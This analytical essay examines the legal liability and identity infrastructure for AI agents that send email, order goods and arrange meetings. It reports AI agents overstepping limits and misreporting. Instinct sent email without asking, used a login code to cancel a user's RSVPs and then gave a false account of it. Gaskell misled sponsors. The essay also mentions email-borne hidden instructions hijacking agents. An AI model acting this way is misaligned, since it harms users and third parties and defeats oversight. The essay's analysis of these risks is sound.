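Suppose Ruth's firm has told Ada never to spend more than £200, but Ada orders £5,000 worth of office chairs from Omar. If Ada were a human employee, Omar could argue that Ada had apparent authority. Under English law, he would need to show that the firm had represented, by words or conduct, that Ada could place such an order, and that he had relied on this. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a company had to pay architects hired by a man its board had allowed to act as managing director without appointing him. Employees generally can't create this authority by claiming to have it, because the representation must come from the employer.

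An address at the firm's domain and the title "purchasing manager" could easily amount to such a representation. The firm issued both, and a supplier would expect a purchasing manager to buy things. The address alone is weaker evidence, because interns have one too. Ada isn't a person, which is a formal obstacle because apparent authority depends on what one person lets another do.

But Omar may not need the doctrine. If Ada is a tool, Ada's email is the firm's own email, and it makes no difference whether Ada had authority to send it. The Singapore court drew on two English cases that support this view. In 1971, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money. In 2007, the High Court held that insurers were bound by policies their software had generated, even while unaware of them.

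This could make it harder for the firm to escape a promise made by its software than one made by a junior employee. The firm could argue that the employee had no authority to buy chairs, but with Ada it would have to show that Omar knew or should have known that something was wrong. A court that found this too harsh could borrow from agency law and ask what Ada's title and address would have led a reasonable supplier to believe. UNCITRAL's guide allows this, because its attribution rule isn't meant to displace the law of agency. On either approach, a modest title would help the firm, because a supplier has less reason to trust a £5,000 order from a "scheduling assistant".

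### The Manchester catering order in English law

The organisers in Manchester hadn't approved the £1,426.20 catering order that they stopped, but this wouldn't by itself have made it invalid.

A caterer's menu or price list is normally only an invitation to place an order. The order is an offer, and there is no contract until the caterer accepts it, usually by confirming the order. The organisers could have withdrawn the offer as long as the caterer heard about it before accepting. But if the caterer had already sent a firm quotation, the agent's order would have been the acceptance. The odd 20 pence suggests the figure came from a quotation or an online basket. A basket would usually have required payment, which the agent couldn't make.

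A court would look for the people who used Gaskell, because neither it nor any other AI agent could be the buyer. Those people would probably be Khubair Nazir, the student behind the project, and perhaps the other two organisers if they were running the event together. They would be personally liable unless they were acting for a company or another organisation. If a human event planner had exceeded their authority, the caterer could have sued the planner, because English law allows a claim against a person who wrongly claims to act for another. Software can't pay damages, so the caterer would have to find the organisers.

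It would then need to prove that those people ran the account, that a reasonable caterer would have read the message as a genuine order, and that a contract existed before anyone cancelled. The organisers couldn't escape liability by saying that none of them had intended to buy food, because English courts judge intention mainly by how a reasonable recipient would understand the message.

An exception applies if the recipient knew the order contained a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers quoted a price for hare skins by the pound when they meant by the piece. The buyer must have realised this, so he couldn't hold them to that price. Food at roughly £28 a head would not have alerted the caterer to a mistake, although an order for 5,000 lunches might have.

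It also wouldn't help the organisers if the agent had ordered the food because it hallucinated that a sponsor was paying, much as o3 invented a budget in the AI Village. That would be a mistake about the reason for buying, not the terms. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), a company agreed to a settlement after getting a date wrong in its calculations. The other side noticed the mistake and kept quiet, but the High Court still held the company to the settlement.

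Even if there was a contract, the caterer couldn't automatically claim the full price. The table uses an assumed cost of £900 for the caterer to fulfil the order.

| Before the cancellation | What the caterer could claim |
| --- | --- |
| There was no contract yet | Nothing |
| There was a contract, but the caterer had spent nothing | £526.20 in lost profit |
| There was a contract, and the caterer had spent £300 on food it couldn't use elsewhere | £826.20 |
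| The caterer had delivered the food | £1,426.20 |

The caterer must take reasonable steps to reduce its loss. If the cancellation let it take another job that evening, it could claim less. The organisers probably couldn't use the 14-day right to cancel that British consumers have for many online purchases, because that right doesn't cover catering for a fixed date.

### If the email says that a human must approve

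The organisers could have avoided most of this by adding a sentence to every email that mentioned spending, such as "This is a provisional request, and no order is valid until a named organiser confirms it by phone." The caterer would then have had no final order to accept, and would have bought any ingredients without that call at its own risk.

The disclaimer "I am an AI and may make mistakes" would be much less useful than the approval notice. It might prompt the caterer to check the quantities, but the message would still be an order. The caterer would have to see the notice before accepting the order, so posting it only on the event's website might not be enough. The organisers would also have to follow their own rule. If they had paid for several earlier orders without confirming any of them, the caterer could reasonably treat the notice as a formality.

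An agent could also falsely claim that the organisers had approved the order. The caterer should still wait for the call, because the organisers had given notice that a person would confirm the order. If they let the agent use the phone, however, the notice would have to specify another check that the agent couldn't complete.

A rule requiring approval for spending wouldn't have covered false statements to sponsors. If Gaskell's use of the Guardian's name had misled a company into signing a sponsorship contract, the company could have tried to cancel it. It could also have claimed damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, unless the organisers proved they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. They hadn't read the email, so proving this would have been hard, and a sponsor's claim could have been at least as strong as the caterer's.

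### Accepted meetings

When Ada accepts a meeting with Omar, neither side normally intends to create legal obligations. If nobody from Ruth's firm turns up, Omar can't sue for breach of contract, even if he has spent £90 on a train ticket and lost half a day's work.

Other parts of English law offer him little help. Someone who relies on a promise can sometimes stop the other side from going back on it, but generally can't bring a claim based on that reliance alone. American courts can go further and enforce a promise without a contract if the person who made it should have expected the other to rely on it. There must also be no other way to avoid injustice, but a missed meeting would rarely be serious enough to meet that test.

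A claim like Moffatt's would also be difficult. The chatbot misdescribed an existing policy, whereas "Ruth will be there" is about the future. Omar would have a better argument if the firm already knew that Ruth would be on a plane, but he would still have to show that the firm had taken legal responsibility for the accuracy of what it told him. The guests Gaskell promised food would face much the same problems, since they had paid nothing to attend.

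Some appointments do create a contract. If Ada books a consultant who charges for late cancellations, the firm may owe the fee. Ruth could let Ada accept ordinary meetings but require approval for any booking with a price or cancellation terms. That would avoid most of the legal risk, but Omar would still lose his train fare.

### New statutes and guidance

California has banned the kind of defence that Rivers saw in Air Canada's argument. AB 316 became law in October 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

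The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It doesn't create a new right to sue, so a plaintiff must still prove everything else the claim requires. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. Language models are well known for inventing facts, so an operator whose agent had invented a discount would have a weak foreseeability argument. The argument would be stronger if the agent had done something that nobody had seen an agent do before.

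In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The guidance states that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It tells businesses to test and monitor their agents and have a person check the agents' decisions. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) adds that the CMA's new direct enforcement powers apply to the conduct of AI agents as they do to human conduct. These powers let the CMA impose fines without first going to court.

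RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the guidance isn't legally binding, but the legislation behind it is. That legislation could help a British customer in Moffatt's position. It probably wouldn't help the Manchester caterer or Omar, because they are acting as businesses, not consumers, when they deal with Gaskell and Ada.

A 2025 ruling from the US state of Georgia shows that warnings about AI errors can sometimes protect a company. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation and lost, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about its errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. An airline would find it harder to rely on a similar warning, because it puts a chatbot on its website so that customers will act on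 the answers.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses such as an unpaid catering bill. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

### Whether existing law is enough

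Courts and lawmakers have so far mostly assumed that existing law is adequate. The Singapore Court of Appeal thought it could adapt the law of mistake to trading programs and that any fundamental redesign was a matter for the legislature. UNCITRAL made its article on unexpected actions optional partly because it assumed countries could use their existing rules. Rivers decided Moffatt's claim under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. This approach helps recipients in practice because their rights stay much the same whether a person or an agent wrote to them.

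The assumption is weakest for rules that depend on what somebody knew or intended. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a discussion paper on cases in which AI causes harm but nobody is legally responsible. One of its more radical options was to give some AI systems legal personality. Legal personality wouldn't help the caterer unless Gaskell also had money or insurance. It could make things worse, because the organisers could leave their debts with an agent that owned nothing.

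Businesses can settle some of the uncertainty by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute hasn't yet approved them. Ruth and Omar could agree, for example, that no order from Ada above £500 is binding unless Ruth confirms it. A caterer that hears from an agent only once is unlikely to have such an agreement.

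Existing law is reasonably clear that whoever runs an agent is usually responsible for an ordinary purchase it makes. It is harder to find that person and recover a small sum from them. Moffatt had a screenshot, a well-known defendant and a tribunal that charged $125, but still waited 15 months after first applying for the refund to get a decision. Someone with a similar claim against the operator of MJ Rathbun wouldn't have known whom to name as the defendant.

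## Agent accounts from Microsoft, Google and Instinct, and proof of identity for outsiders

Before Omar can complain about a promise that Ada Finch made, he has to know who runs Ada. Microsoft and Google have designed agent accounts that let a firm trace a message to a particular agent and, in Microsoft's case, to an employee accountable for it. Very little of this information reaches anyone outside the firm.

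### Creating Ada in Microsoft 365

Suppose Ruth's firm creates Ada in Microsoft 365. The firm starts from a blueprint, Microsoft's shared template for agents, and creates an agent identity. Microsoft's *Entra Agent Users* explains that an agent identity can hold permissions and call other programs, but can't have a mailbox or appear in the organisation chart. (That page belongs to the working notes of a Microsoft software project, so it is more detailed but less authoritative than the official documentation.) To have a mailbox, Ada needs a second identity, the agent's user account.

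An administrator must first give the blueprint permission to create user accounts. The firm must then name Ada's agent identity as the new account's parent. Each agent identity can have at most one user account, and nobody can move the account to a different parent later. Ada's address therefore stays with the same agent identity, which makes old logs easier to interpret. But the firm can change the language model or the instructions behind that identity, so two emails from Ada may come from quite different software.

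Ada has no password. To open Ada's calendar, the software takes three steps, each of which produces a token, a digital pass that other services accept.

1. The blueprint presents its credential and receives a token.
2. The agent identity exchanges that token for one of its own.
3. The agent identity presents both tokens, names the user account and receives a third token, which the calendar treats as a user's.

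No person takes part in this. An administrator has to approve what the agent identity may do as Ada only once, and the approval lasts until somebody withdraws it or deletes the account. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* says that agent accounts are exempt from multi-factor authentication, the second check that people often complete on a phone, because they have no means of completing it. The firm can still use its other access rules to restrict or block Ada.

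At this stage Ada has an account but no mailbox or calendar. These come with a licence, such as Microsoft 365 E5, which a firm might also buy for an employee. The mailbox is usually ready 10 to 15 minutes after the firm assigns the licence, though it can take a day. Colleagues can then find Ada in the organisation chart, open a profile card and mention Ada in a document. The directory marks the account as an agent's.

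The agent also has a sponsor, a person accountable for it. In the project notes, the sponsor is the agent's human manager in the organisation chart. If Ruth is Ada's sponsor, a colleague who gets an odd message from Ada knows to ask Ruth. Ruth doesn't necessarily read Ada's mail, and she may not have approved a particular meeting. If Ruth leaves, the firm needs to name another sponsor.

Deleting Ada's agent identity also deletes the user account, so a forgotten mailbox doesn't stay open without an agent. An administrator can also delete only the user account.

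Parts of the system were unfinished in mid-2026. In June, Microsoft's documentation still described Agent 365, its product for registering and managing agents, as available through an early-access programme, with features that might change. The command that creates agent user accounts was still in beta in May, according to the project notes.

The notes also report that some people had seven or eight agent sessions open at once. At that rate, a company with 100,000 employees could need at least 700,000 accounts, but the default limit for a company with a verified domain is 300,000 directory entries of all kinds. The project considered a pool of accounts that agents would borrow and return, but rejected it partly because each account would keep its old permissions and log entries when the next person's agent borrowed it. An investigator could then blame the wrong person. The notes recommend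 reserving full accounts for long-running agents and giving short sessions a lighter kind of identity.

### Google's agents for teams

Google announced a similar product, the Gemini agent, on 8 October 2026. *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026) presents it as a single agent for work that answers questions, produces documents and writes code. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, says it can be one person's assistant or work for a whole team, for example as its project manager (quoted in CBS News, *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code*, 2026).

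Agents that work as team members can have their own accounts. *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026) highlights the Gmail account, and Wprost's *Gemini pracuje jak kolega z zespołu. Google pokazuje agenta AI dla firm* adds a calendar, file storage and an entry in the company's address book. In an example from Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), a marketing manager in a group chat asks an events agent for a document about a product launch. The agent shares the document with the group and answers comments on it under its own name, which also appears with its edits in the document's version history.

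Google records everything such an agent does under the agent's name, not an employee's. But if three managers share the events agent, its name on an email won't show which manager asked for the email, and the firm would have to match it with the chat message that prompted it. Gemini can also split a job among temporary "sub-agents", each with its own identity, so an investigator might trace a mistake to a sub-agent that no longer exists and then have to find out which agent created it.

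These records are useful only if one agent can't pass for another. Google addresses this with attested identity, in which the platform, rather than the agent, confirms which agent is acting. In April 2026 Google Cloud promised a "cryptographically secure identity" and a clear audit trail for every agent on its agent-building platform. An agent that falsely called itself the finance assistant in an email would still appear in the log under its real identity.

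In October the Gemini agent was in private preview, and Shopify and PayPal were among the companies that had tested it. Google intended to offer it soon to firms on some of its business plans and later to the general public, but had not announced prices.

Google gives the example of an agent that works out from earlier conversations who should attend a meeting, checks their calendars and writes to guests outside the firm. Those guests can't see the company directory or the log.

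### Instinct and its users' inboxes

Instinct is a personal assistant that people reach by text message or phone call. It connects to a user's email, calendar and messaging apps, and can use a device's location and screen, according to The Indian Express' *Instinct fixes WhatsApp disruption* (2026). It has its own computer and phone number, and gained its own email address in September 2026. By mid-September it had more than 100,000 users, according to an unnamed source cited by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). The complaints that made it notorious date from August, when it handled email through its users' accounts.

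In one of several cases reported by the news site TechCrunch, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, discovered that Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The email was harmless, and she called the assistant "a little naughty", but she told it that it had broken her trust, and she disconnected her email. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* summarises the reply from Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, which said it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions. The summary doesn't specify which actions Instinct can still take without asking.

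In a post collected by the privacy-compliance company Captain Compliance, another user was worried after Instinct took a sign-up code from their email to complete a restaurant booking. That user wanted the booking, but in a worse case, Instinct used a login code from a man's inbox to cancel his RSVPs, then gave him a false account of how it had done so. The event hosts would have had every reason to think he had cancelled them himself. Because the code was genuine, the RSVP service's log might show only that he had signed in as usual.

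Claire Vo, who had also tried Instinct, said that she disconnected her Google account at 11 a.m. and received a summary of her email at 2 p.m. Instinct told her it had kept earlier messages so that it could search them. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI hazards, instead describes Instinct as continuing to access inboxes after users had revoked permission. Keeping old copies and accessing an account without permission are different faults with different remedies. Vo's report fits the first better, but it relies on the explanation of an agent that misled another user. Google's records could settle the matter by showing whether Instinct made any requests to her account after 11 a.m.

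The company updated its privacy policy on 17 November. It now promises to stop using and keeping data that came directly from Google Workspace once the user disconnects, unless the law requires otherwise. For other services, it may keep data it has already collected until the user separately asks for it to be deleted.

### What an own address would change for Instinct's users

Suppose Instinct could use only its own address and had no access to anyone's inbox.

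| Complaint | With only its own address |
| --- | --- |
| It sends an email without asking | It could still do so, but under its own name and not the user's |
| It reads a login code and acts in the user's account | The code would go to the user's inbox, which it couldn't open |
| It gives a false account of what it did | No change |
| It keeps copies of email after the user disconnects | It would have only what people had sent or forwarded to it |

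The greatest benefit is in the second row. Someone who wanted Instinct to manage a booking could give it one code. This would expose only the account that the code belongs to, rather than every account that uses the same inbox for logins.

A user who gives Instinct its own address but leaves their inbox connected gets hardly any of this protection. Many people will probably do that, because an assistant that can find a flight confirmation itself is more convenient than one that needs it forwarded. An agent with its own address also remains open to instructions hidden in email, the weakness that led Alex Cohen, co-founder of Hello Patient, to delete his Instinct account.

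Google is introducing a safeguard for agents that work inside other people's accounts. From 1 February 2027, it will start requiring outside AI agents to connect to Workspace through its interfaces for agents, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). These interfaces require the user's confirmation before an agent sends an email. Each agent also needs its own identifier, which lets administrators and users distinguish it from an ordinary application. If the rule had covered Stanton's account, Instinct would have needed her approval to send email from it.

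This safeguard is harder to apply to an agent with its own account, such as Ada, because the agent is the account's only user. The firm could have someone confirm Ada's emails, but that would take up some of the time Ada was supposed to save. Otherwise, Ada can write to strangers with less supervision than an agent working in Ruth's mailbox.

### One invitation from Ada to Omar

Ruth's colleague Priya asks Ada in a group chat to arrange a half-hour call with Omar on Thursday. Ada finds a time in Priya's calendar and sends Omar an invitation. He accepts, but on Thursday nobody joins the call.

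An administrator at the firm can find the invitation in Ada's mailbox and the matching sign-in in the log. The sign-in is linked to Ada's agent identity, and the directory lists Ruth as Ada's sponsor. Ruth is accountable for Ada but has never heard of the meeting. To learn that Priya asked for it, the administrator has to find her chat message, which is fairly easy if she made the request in the chat rather than by phone and the firm keeps its chats.

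Omar sees only Ada's name and the firm's domain. Ruth's name and the label identifying Ada as an agent appear only in the firm's directory. If Omar replies to ask what happened, his message goes to Ada.

The chain therefore breaks in two places. Inside the firm, the account leads to the sponsor but not necessarily to the person who wanted the meeting. The firm could fix this by having the software store the requester's name with every event Ada creates. The chain also breaks for Omar, who is outside the firm and can't trace the invitation to a person there. A line in the invitation such as "Ada is an AI agent working for Priya, who is on this number" would solve his problem on Thursday.

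But Omar can't check that line. A fraudster with a lookalike domain could write the same thing, and so could Ada if it had misunderstood who asked for the meeting. He may not care if it's only a half-hour call, but if Ada were ordering £5,000 worth of chairs or asking for his bank details, he would want evidence that didn't come from Ada.

### Identifiers that outsiders could look up

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, which might include past incidents, safety certificates and whom to contact to shut the system down. Chan and colleagues compare these identifiers with those of aircraft, which let an investigator find the records of one particular plane as well as information about others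 of the same model. They think identifiers are most warranted for systems that could have a large effect, such as those that make payments or contact people.

Such an identifier would have helped Shambaugh when he was looking for MJ Rathbun's operator. A registry could have forwarded his complaint to the operator, or given the operator's name to a court, without publishing it. Car number plates work much the same way, since most passers-by can't find out who owns a car but the police can.

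Large websites already want to know which agents are visiting them. Amazon banned Muse, Meta's personal agent, in October 2026, citing privacy and security risks, and complained that Meta hadn't told it beforehand that the agent would use its shop. But a company that can recognise agents can also exclude its competitors' agents. In November several Instinct users reported that WhatsApp, which Meta owns, had banned them, which raised suspicions that Meta's restrictions on other companies' agents were responsible. An operator has good reason not to use an identifier for its agent if the identifier mainly gets the agent blocked.

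An identifier by itself doesn't prove much, because anyone can copy it from one email into another. It also doesn't show what the agent has permission to do.

### How a mail program would check a signed delegation

Authenticated delegation is meant to supply that proof through a signed statement of who authorised an agent and for what. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, two standards that websites use for logins and permissions. One token identifies the user and a second identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, links the two and states what the agent may do and for how long.

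The proof relies on digital signatures. The signer has a private key that it keeps secret and a matching public key that it publishes. Software combines the private key with a text to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but no one can feasibly produce a new one without the private key. If someone changes even one character of the text, the check fails.

South and colleagues designed their system mainly for agents that use online services, but a version for email could work in a similar way. Ruth's firm would sign a delegation with these contents:

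- The agent is Ada Finch, an AI system, and Ada's public key is attached.
- Priya, in purchasing, authorised it.
- Ada may arrange meetings of up to an hour for Priya but may not buy anything.
- The permission ends on 31 December.
- People can call the firm's main number with questions.

Ada's software would attach this delegation to the invitation and sign the whole message with Ada's own private key. Omar's mail program would then make five checks.

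1. It gets the firm's public key from the firm's domain, where mail servers already look for the keys that verify email, and checks the signature on the delegation. A fraudster who changed "may not buy anything" would fail this check.
2. It uses Ada's public key to check the signature on the invitation. This stops someone who has copied the delegation from an old email from attaching it to a new one.
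3. It checks that the invitation names Omar as the recipient and is recent, so that nobody can resend a genuine invitation to other people.
4. It compares the request with the permission. A half-hour call with Priya is within the limits, but an order for chairs isn't.
5. It checks the end date and asks the firm's server whether the firm has withdrawn the permission early.

If everything is in order, Omar's program can show him that Ada is an AI agent, that the firm lets it arrange meetings for Priya, and which number to ring. He no longer has to rely on Ada's own claims about this.

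He can be sure that Priya let Ada arrange meetings of this kind, but not that she asked for this one. A valid signature also doesn't make the rest of the message true. Gaskell's operators could have signed a delegation allowing it to write to sponsors, and every email it sent about the Guardian's interest would have passed the five checks. For an important order, the firm could sign a separate delegation that names the goods and the price. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, takes this approach to purchases, using signed "mandates" to record what a buyer has authorised.

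A signed limit could also matter in a dispute. If Ada ordered chairs under a delegation that ruled out purchases, Omar would find it hard to argue that he reasonably believed the order was authorised. A delegation that allowed orders up to £500 would help him, because the firm couldn't easily deny an order for £400. A firm may prefer to leave Ada's authority vague for that reason, but it would then have less protection against an order for £5,000.

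The same technique could help an agent verify who is writing to it. If Ash's software had required a signature from Wendler's private key before deleting anything, the impostor's display name would not have been enough.

### What NIST is working on

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments until 2 April. The paper proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, to AI agents. Its questions included how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, how to keep logs that nobody can alter, and how to connect an action to the person who authorised it.

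The same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agent security and identity. A common standard would help Omar because his mail program can't be expected to understand each supplier's own kind of delegation.

The concept paper's examples were agents that businesses use internally, for office work, security and software development. That is a sensible place to start, because an employer controls both the agent and the systems it uses. But the first results are therefore likely to improve the part of the chain that already works best. For example, Ruth's firm could get a more reliable log, while Omar would still see the same invitation as before.

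### What a signed delegation would cost and reveal

Ruth's firm would have to manage keys, keep each agent's permissions up to date and run a server for checking whether a permission has been withdrawn. For a large company, this is a modest addition to what it already does for its employees, but a student who runs one agent would depend on a vendor to do it. The delegation is also useless until Omar's mail program can read it.

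The history of email authentication suggests that this could take a long time. A group of email companies introduced DMARC, the check on the domain in the "From" line, in 2012, but Google and Yahoo did not require bulk senders to use it until 2024. Senders had little reason to adopt the check before receivers insisted on it. Google and Microsoft are in a better position this time because they make the agents and run many of the mailboxes that send and receive email.

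Delegations could also reveal too much. If every invitation names Priya and describes her task, strangers can learn who works on what at the firm. If Ada uses the same identifier everywhere, suppliers could compare identifiers and work out who else the firm is meeting. The firm could name a department instead of a person, and Ada could use a different identifier with each supplier. Using different identifiers would make it harder for a victim to recognise the same agent in two incidents, although the firm could still keep a private list of which ones belong to Ada.

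Even the fifth check reduces Omar's privacy. When his program checks with the firm's server that the permission is still valid, the request reveals to the firm that he has received the message, and perhaps that he has just opened it. The firm could avoid this by issuing delegations that last only a day, which would make the check unnecessary. An attacker who stole one could then use it for at most a day.

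### Stolen keys and operators who opt out

A thief who has Ada's private key can sign as Ada, and Omar's program will accept the signature. Signed delegation would then be worse than ordinary email in one respect, because Omar would have been told that the sender was verified and might be less careful.

A firm can limit the damage if it notices the theft. Google says that withdrawing an agent's cloud identity ends its access immediately, according to Help Net Security, but this doesn't recall messages that outsiders have already received. An attacker may not need to steal anything. If hidden instructions in an email cause Ada to invite the firm's customers to a fraudulent meeting, Ada's software will sign the invitations with the real key. The fourth check would catch them only if the delegation limited whom Ada could invite.

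Operators who want to stay hidden can decline to take part. MJ Rathbun's operator, who never gave Shambaugh a name, probably wouldn't have registered the agent. An unsigned email doesn't prove that a human wrote it, and most honest people would keep sending unsigned emails for years.

Mail providers could demand a delegation from every agent, but they would first have to recognise which senders were agents. They can do this for accounts they issue to agents, but would have more difficulty with an agent that opens a free webmail account by itself. A rule based on what the message asks for would be more practical. Omar could refuse any new customer's order that came without a signed authority, whether a person or a program sent it, and an operator who opted out would lose the sale.

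### Whether people would use the information

No large trial has tested whether recipients are better off with signed delegations. Experience with web browsers gives some reason for doubt. Browsers used to display a company's verified legal name next to its website's address if the company had bought a special certificate. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), most of them at Google, found in *The Web's Identity Crisis* that people behaved much the same when Chrome stopped showing the name. Google moved the name to a menu that year.

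Omar could easily ignore "verified agent of Ruth's firm" in the same way. The parts of the system that don't rely on his attention, such as a mail program that blocks an order the agent isn't permitted to place, are more promising. The phone number could also be useful, because he would look for it only after something had gone wrong, when he had a reason to read it.

A trial could start with a few hundred suppliers who already receive invitations from agents. Half would get ordinary invitations and half would get signed ones with a contact. The researchers could then send both groups forged orders, cancel some of the meetings, and record how many people were deceived and how long the others took to reach someone who could help.
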